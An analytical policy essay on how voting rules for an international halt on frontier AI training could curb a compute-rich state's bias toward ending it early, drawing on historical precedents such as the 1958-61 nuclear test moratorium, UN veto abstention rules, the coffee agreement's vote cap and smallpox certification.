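The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 depended on separate promises by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the other two did the same (Burr and Montford 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*). The year would begin on 31 October, when negotiations for a permanent ban opened in Geneva. All three countries carried out last-minute tests in the preceding weeks. AI developers might well rush training runs in the same way if they knew when a halt would start.

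The Soviet Union continued testing for a few days after the talks began. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he continued the suspension for the time being. In 1959 the Americans and British extended their promises to 31 December. The Soviet Union then announced that it would not resume testing until another country did, according to Time.

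Finke warns that an expiry date gives interested groups a moment to coordinate their lobbying. Something like this happened in late 1959. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reports that for a year there had been almost no public argument about the suspension of nuclear tests, until Nelson Rockefeller, New York's governor, called for new tests as the deadline approached. The Pentagon was also pressing for them.

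Two days before the deadline, Eisenhower confirmed in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the American promise would lapse. The United States considered itself free to resume nuclear testing, but would announce it before doing so and continue weapons research in the meantime.

Yet none of the three tested for another 20 months. France, which had made no such promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The three had reason to avoid being the first to resume. In July 1961, India's government warned that any state that resumed testing would be primarily responsible for the consequences. The American ambassador to the United Nations wanted to use this warning against Moscow (Stevenson, 1961, *Memorandum by the Ambassador to the United Nations (Stevenson)*).

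By then the Soviet Union had decided to resume. In the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61* (1961), American intelligence analysts thought Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. Soviet commanders wanted tests, especially for missile defence, and preparations at test sites had been under way for months. When the United States still had not resumed by late summer and the Berlin crisis was getting worse, Soviet leaders stopped waiting for it to go first.

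The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and it began on 1 September. The White House (1961) responded that the United States now had to decide what its own national interests required. On 5 September Kennedy ordered American underground tests to resume (*Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, 1961), and the first took place ten days later. By 17 September the Soviet Union had carried out eleven tests, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

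One government resumed testing without any vote, and the other followed within weeks. But the 20 months after the American promise expired are some evidence that fear of blame can restrain states even without a binding rule. That fear would probably do less to restrain AI training, because a government could hide or deny a training run far more easily than a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. A training halt could also deprive companies of revenue from new models, whereas the test moratorium involved no comparable loss. And states would need less time to prepare to resume, since their data centres would still be running existing models.

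### States that a halt cannot do without

The best argument for giving powerful states a large say is that they can leave. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. An agreement can't work without both countries, so its terms have to accommodate their strategic interests. Scher and colleagues add that other major powers will join only if membership serves their security and economic interests.

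American policy in 2026 shows how hard it could be to find such terms. After his September summit with Xi, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

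A halt must leave each indispensable state better off than no halt would. But this is a poor argument for weighting votes by compute, because China, with 10 votes, is as indispensable as the United States, with 72. If votes were allocated by indispensability, the two would have equal power, as they would on the council that Scher and colleagues propose.

Giving A enough votes to end the halt matters even if A could also end it by leaving. A state that leaves must do so openly, take the blame and face whatever penalties the members agreed on at the start. A state with enough votes can end the halt lawfully and avoid all of that. In the example, a loss of 2.0 from leaving would keep A in the halt until year 15.0, but only if A could not vote to end it in year 6.9.

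## Which voting rules would reduce the conflict, and what would they cost?

In the timing model, A has 72 votes, B 10 and C 18. A can lawfully end the halt in year 6.9, but the world does best to resume in year 15.0. To stop A from doing so that early, drafters could take away some or all of its votes, make its support for resumption count for less than its opposition, or change what it stands to gain and lose. They could also keep the votes as they are and ask somebody else to judge whether training is safe. Some of these remedies lead to resumption in year 15.0, others delay it past then, and most give A more reason to leave.

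### Abstention

The United Nations has tried the most direct remedy, barring an interested state from voting. Five of its Security Council's fifteen members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) are permanent and can veto decisions. But under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, in decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting". This rule was a compromise between the Americans and British, who thought that no state should judge its own case, and the Soviet Union, which wanted an unrestricted veto. As a result, the duty to abstain does not cover sanctions or military action.

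*In Hindsight* (2014), by the research group Security Council Report, counts only six members that ever abstained because of this rule. Britain abstained in 1947 over its disputes with Albania and Egypt, and India and Pakistan abstained between 1950 and 1953 over their conflict with each other. The last was Argentina, on 23 June 1960, after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann from its territory. Four of the six were elected members, which had no veto to give up.

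Members stopped invoking the rule, though nobody repealed it. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a draft resolution that would have declared a referendum in Crimea invalid. Sievers and Daws (2017) record in *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* that no member said Russia had to abstain. In 2022, when Russia vetoed a draft about its invasion of Ukraine, Norway raised the point, but only after the vote.

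The wording lets a state avoid the rule by denying that there is a dispute, denying that it is a party, or claiming that the Council is acting under another chapter of the Charter. Somebody then has to rule on the claim, and a permanent member could probably veto that ruling too. The other permanent members rarely challenge such claims, since a precedent could later be used to block their own vetoes.

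Even a strong case that a state must abstain can be disputed. Russia cast the only vote against a 2024 draft calling for an end to the fighting in Sudan. Bhattacharjee (2026), in *The Judge Who Armed the War*, argues that Russia's involvement in that war made it a party to the dispute, but accepts that lawyers could dispute whether the duty to abstain covered the draft. In March 2026, Liechtenstein and 13 other states circulated a draft General Assembly resolution to define "party to a dispute", according to Security Council Report's *April 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

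An AI agreement could avoid this argument by setting a numerical threshold. If it barred any state with more than a third of the world's compute from voting on resumption, nobody would have to rule on that state's motives.

With A excluded, 28 votes remain. C has a majority with 18, so it decides alone and training resumes in year 19.2. The world loses 1.4 years of gain compared with the best date, rather than the 12.0 it loses when A decides. If C's members vote separately, training could resume earlier, because B's 10 votes and just over 4 of C's would also make a majority. The halt would then end when the least patient quarter of C was ready.

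The rule would be lopsided, though, because C also has a conflict of interest, which favours waiting. An even-handed rule would exclude C too, but no large group of states would accept leaving the decision to B, which has a tenth of the original votes.

A would also have to wait 12 years longer than it wanted, with no say in the decision. It would lose 3.9 years of world gain by waiting, so only a heavy penalty would keep it from leaving.

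A gentler rule would let the interested state vote but require it to explain its vote. Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of a Security Council veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. It met under this rule on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia had blocked a panel of experts, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Publicity doesn't seem to have restrained the permanent members much. They vetoed seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, and cast four vetoes in 2025.

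The states that have made voluntary promises about how they will vote are those with the least to give up. According to Security Council Report, 130 UN member states support a code of conduct on votes about mass atrocities. France and Britain are the only permanent members among them, and neither has cast a veto since 1989.

### A cap on votes

A cap limits the size of the largest holder's vote without removing it. The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 is a close precedent. It divided 1,000 votes among importing countries, mostly in proportion to how much they bought, but allowed no country more than 400. The United States bought about half of the coffee on the world market, so the cap held it to 400 votes. Important decisions needed two-thirds of the importers' votes and two-thirds of the exporters', counted separately, which meant the United States could block such a decision but could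 not force one through.

A cap of 40 votes for A could mean two things. If the agreement cancels A's other 32 votes, A has 40 out of 68, which is still a majority. If it shares them among the other members in proportion to their existing votes, as the coffee agreement in effect did, A has 40 out of 100, B about 21 and C about 39. The dates differ a great deal:

| What happens to A's 32 surplus votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds quota | 75% quota |
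|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement cancels them | Year 6.9 | Year 15.0 | Year 19.2 |
| B and C receive them | Year 15.0 | Year 19.2 | Year 19.2 |

Under the rules that give a date of year 15.0, A needs B's support and gets it then. Under the rules that give year 19.2, A and B together don't have enough votes and have to wait for C. With cancelled votes and a 75% quota, they are one vote short, so one small state in C could move the date by four years.

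If votes above a cap disappear, the cap has to be quite low to have any effect. A could still pass a resumption alone with 56 votes under a two-thirds quota, or with 29 under a simple majority.

A cap stops A from ending the halt alone, but not from buying support. A could compensate B for agreeing to an earlier date, or offer cheap chips to a third of C. A could also get around the cap if votes depend on where the chips are, because its companies could build data centres in friendly countries, whose governments would then cast the votes A had lost. Counting chips by owner would prevent this, but it would raise the disputes over ownership that make national shares so hard to settle.

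A would probably find a cap easier to accept than abstention. Under a cap, it would keep its power to block a resumption, and by waiting until year 15.0 it would lose 2.0 years of world gain instead of 3.9.

### Counting a "no" for more than a "yes"

A compute-rich state's vote to keep the halt is better evidence than its vote to end it, because a bias towards resuming would not lead it to vote against resuming. A voting rule could therefore count the state's opposition in full, but let its support lift the halt only if states with less to gain also consented.

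Suppose a resumption needs a majority of all 100 votes and also a majority of the 28 that B and C hold. C controls the second majority, so training resumes in year 19.2, just as it does when A abstains. If the second threshold were only a third of those 28 votes, B's 10 would be enough and training would resume in year 15.0. A drafter who doesn't trust A might require a large majority of the other states' votes without noticing that this lets the most cautious of them decide when training resumes.

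Counting A's "no" in full is better than making A abstain when A knows something the others don't. Suppose A's own tests show in year 19 that the risk is still 5%, while everyone else thinks it is about 0.2%. If A had to abstain, it could only warn against lifting the halt, and C would soon lift it. A's "no" vote would let it keep the halt in place.

The weakness is that A might have other reasons to vote "no". A state that wanted to freeze its lead in models could block a safe resumption for as long as the lead lasted. Drafters could limit this by letting A delay a decision for only a year or two unless other states joined it. Similarly, the British House of Lords has since 1949 been able to delay most bills for about a year but not stop them.

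Company law has long dealt with the same problem. A controlling shareholder may want the company to make a deal with another business they own, on terms that cheat the other shareholders. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware. In *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), the state's Supreme Court ruled that judges should defer to a controlling shareholder's buyout of the rest of a company if independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders had both freely approved it. Without both approvals, the controller might have to prove in court that the deal was fair. In 2024 the court extended this test to other deals that gave a controller a special benefit.

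Delaware's legislature weakened these protections in March 2025. Most deals now need only one of the two approvals, and only a deal that takes a public company private still needs both. Under the new law, a shareholder with less than a third of the voting power also generally doesn't count as a controller.

Lawmakers made the change because companies were leaving. Tesla had moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, others were threatening to follow, and Delaware depends heavily on the fees companies pay. An AI agreement would face the same pressure, since the state the rule was meant to restrain would also be the one whose departure would hurt the agreement most. Delaware at least had courts to enforce the protection that remained.

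A few AI proposals contain a version of this rule. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) requires the founding governments' consent to major decisions. But those founders are American allies, and four of them are on the list because of their role in making chips, so they have a stake in the outcome. Finke suggests naming in advance a subset of members whose agreement would be enough to relax the limits if unanimity looks out of reach. This subset could serve the same purpose as B in the example if negotiators chose members whose stakes balanced one another, but they would more likely choose members for their power.

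### Sharing the benefits

Unlike these rules, sharing the benefits changes what A wants. If A's share of the world's gain falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and C's rises from 0.3 to 0.7, each bloc's share of the gain matches its share of the harm. All three then prefer year 15.0, so the weights no longer matter.

States have used shared benefits to settle a conflict over hunting. By 1911 hunters from several countries were killing fur seals in the North Pacific faster than the herds could breed. The United States and Russia owned most of the islands where the seals bred, while Canadian and Japanese ships caught them at sea. The four governments banned hunting at sea (Britain signed for Canada), and the two island owners gave Canada and Japan 15% each of the skins they took on land. All four countries then gained from a larger herd, and the seals recovered. The treaty ended in 1941 after Japan withdrew.

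To share on the scale the example requires, A would have to hand over 0.4 years of world gain every year, four-fifths of what it would otherwise receive. After five years it would have given away 2.0, which is as much as it would lose in total by waiting until year 15.0, so A would rather lose the vote than share.

Sharing gains for a limited time costs less than sharing them permanently, but it reduces the conflict of interest only if the end date doesn't depend on when training resumes. Suppose A has to share its gains for the first ten years after training resumes. Resuming a year earlier would also end the sharing a year earlier, so A would still get one more year of its full gain and would vote for the same date as it would without sharing.

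Suppose that A has to share its gains until year 20 of the agreement, whenever training resumes. Each year of earlier resumption is then worth only a tenth of the world's gain to A, so A prefers to resume in year 15.0. C also prefers year 15.0, because it would collect its larger share for five years. A would transfer a total of 2.0 years of world gain. The sharing must not end too early, because if it stopped in year 10, A would vote to resume training that year.

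Companies could undermine a fixed end date by delaying profits until after it, such as by charging little in the early years to win customers. That might not be so bad, since low prices also share the benefits. A may also be unable to hand over some of its gain. If half of that gain were military or diplomatic advantage, A's benefit share could fall no lower than 0.25, and A would still vote to resume in year 10.4.

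A politically realistic offer might be modest. Forethought's plan, for example, reserves 10% of the project's equity for countries that agree not to train frontier models, with half split equally between countries and half according to population. These countries would also get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. If a similar scheme moved a tenth of the world's gain from A to C, their preferred dates would move only a little closer together, A's from year 6.9 to year 8.0 and C's from year 19.2 to year 17.8.

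### Liability and deposits

Drafters could instead raise A's share of the harm by making it liable for damage, as international law already does for states that launch satellites. Under a 1972 convention, the launching state must pay for damage its satellite causes on the ground, even if no one was careless. After a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada spent about 14 million Canadian dollars on the clean-up, claimed 6 million, and accepted 3 million in 1981.

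No state could pay for a catastrophe that justified an AI halt, so liability alone would leave much of A's bias in place.

A deposit avoids the problem of collecting, because A pays before anything goes wrong, but it can't be more than A can afford. Suppose A deposits five years of world gain, equal to everything it would earn from AI in ten years, and loses it if a catastrophe happens. That raises A's harm share from 10% to 10.5% and delays its vote by about three months. In an extinction, the deposit would add nothing to A's loss, because A would already be losing everything.

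The deposit would work better if A lost it after a smaller accident, such as a system escaping from a test site. If such accidents were 20 times as likely as a catastrophe, the same deposit would delay A's vote by three and a half years, to year 10.4. But A would then have a strong financial reason to hide accidents, and other states would learn less about the danger they were voting on.

The best use for a deposit may be to discourage A from leaving. A loses 3.9 years of world gain by waiting until C's date, so the threat of forfeiting a deposit worth 5 would be enough to keep it in. The deposit would have to be held where A could not seize it. But even a major power can lose money it keeps abroad, and Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. That precedent could make A reluctant to pay.

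### Certifying the facts before the vote

States voting on resumption judge both how dangerous training is and whether that danger is acceptable. An agreement could separate these judgments. States would set the conditions for resumption at the start, an independent body would certify when researchers and governments had met them, and states would then vote only on whether to resume training.

The World Health Organization did this with smallpox. It required at least two years of active searching without a case before a region could count as free of the disease, and sent international commissions to check. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977. An independent commission certified eradication in December 1979, and the WHO's member states accepted its finding in May 1980.

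In the example, the body would issue its certificate in year 15.0, when the risk fell to 0.5%. A could not vote to resume before then, and would do so as soon as it could. With a two-thirds quota, training would therefore resume on the best date, even though A keeps all 72 of its votes. With an 85% quota, C could still delay resumption until year 19.2.

The body would not need to be very accurate to improve on A's judgment. If it estimated the risk at half its true level, it would issue the certificate three and a half years early. It would have to underestimate the risk fivefold to do as badly as A's own vote.

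Smallpox was an easier case, of course. Doctors could recognise it on sight, and no government profited from declaring it gone too soon. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a much larger AI model would be safe. Finke considers asking an expert council to forecast the chance of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. He also sketches narrower conditions:

- mathematical proof that a system cannot produce harmful output, or a proven limit on how likely it is to do so
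- a capable model whose outputs researchers can explain completely from the concepts it uses internally
- a published plan from each member for dealing with job losses and international tension

Finke acknowledges that many developers consider provable safety unattainable, so a condition requiring it could make the halt permanent. He also does not think any of these conditions would be enough alone.

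Even if the conditions are fixed early, choosing the acceptable level of risk is still a political decision. A would argue for 2.5% and C for about 0.2%. But they would argue about it at the start, when A still wants a halt and has something to lose if the talks fail.

The certifiers could develop their own bias. Like elected officials, they would fear blame for a catastrophe more than for delay, so they might wait too long.

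### Who appoints and pays the certifiers?

An interested state that could not control the certifiers' findings might still be able to stop them from working. The Security Council set up a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on Iran, which European governments had restored in September 2025. The Council had to accept the panel's members. In April 2026 the UN Secretariat proposed eight people, and Russia and China rejected all of them, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The Council had also not agreed on a chair for the sanctions committee. In September, with the panel still unable to work, Russia and China vetoed an extension of its mandate that had received 11 votes in favour.

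Russia and China said the sanctions had expired in October 2025, so the panel had no legal basis. The United States and Britain said Russia and China were protecting Iran, and Britain pointed out that Russia had been getting Iranian-designed drones. Russia had already ended a similar panel on North Korea in 2024 while, according to Britain, it was receiving North Korean missiles. Whether or not the legal argument was sound, states with a stake in the panel's findings were able to prevent them.

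The United States used the same method against the World Trade Organization's appeals body, which had ruled against it in several disputes. It blocked appointments until, in December 2019, the body had too few members to hear cases.

Funding gives large states another source of influence. In early 2026 the United States had paid about $160 million of the more than $4 billion it owed the United Nations, according to a Reuters report cited in Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine’s peace resolution with 107 votes*. A certifying body that relied on A for most of its yearly budget would know that it might lose that money if A disliked its findings.

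Drafters could reduce both problems by addressing them at signature. Members could appoint the certifiers for long terms and pay several years of costs into a fund before the halt began. If members later failed to agree on a replacement, an outsider they had accepted in advance could choose one, as happens in international arbitration when the parties cannot agree on an arbitrator.

If training could resume without a certificate when the body stopped working, A would gain by paralysing the body. If a certificate were always required, A would have every reason to keep the body running, but a state that wanted the halt to last forever could paralyse it by blocking appointments. Ending the halt too early does the world more harm than ending it too late, so always requiring a certificate looks safer, provided that A doesn't use the deadlock as an excuse to leave.

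### Comparing the remedies

These remedies can be combined. For example, a certificate could set the earliest date for a vote, and a deposit could discourage A from leaving before then. The table considers each remedy separately. A's loss is what it gives up compared with resuming in year 6.9, measured in years of world gain. A larger loss means a stronger temptation to leave.

| Remedy | Halt ends | Bias removed | Bias introduced | Risk of deadlock | Risk of exit |
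|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A abstains, simple majority of the rest | Year 19.2 | A's haste | C's excess caution | Low if C votes together | High (A loses 3.9) |
| Cap of 40, surplus cancelled, two-thirds quota | Year 15.0 | A's power to decide alone | B can sell its support | Medium, since A can still block | Medium (2.0) |
| A's "yes" needs most of the other votes | Year 19.2 | A's haste | C's caution, and A can freeze its lead | High, since A or C can refuse | High (3.9) |
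| A's "yes" needs a third of the other votes | Year 15.0 | A's haste | B's stake decides, and A can freeze its lead | Medium | Medium (2.0) |
| A shares its gains until year 20 | Year 15.0 | A's haste and C's caution | Companies postpone profits | Low | High (4.0, including the shared gains) |
| Deposit of 5, lost after a smaller accident, two-thirds quota | Year 10.4 | Less than half of A's haste | A hides accidents | Low | Low if A also forfeits it by leaving |
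| Certificate at 0.5% risk, two-thirds quota | Year 15.0 | A's haste | Certifiers fear blame and wait | High if states can block appointments or funds | Medium (2.0) |
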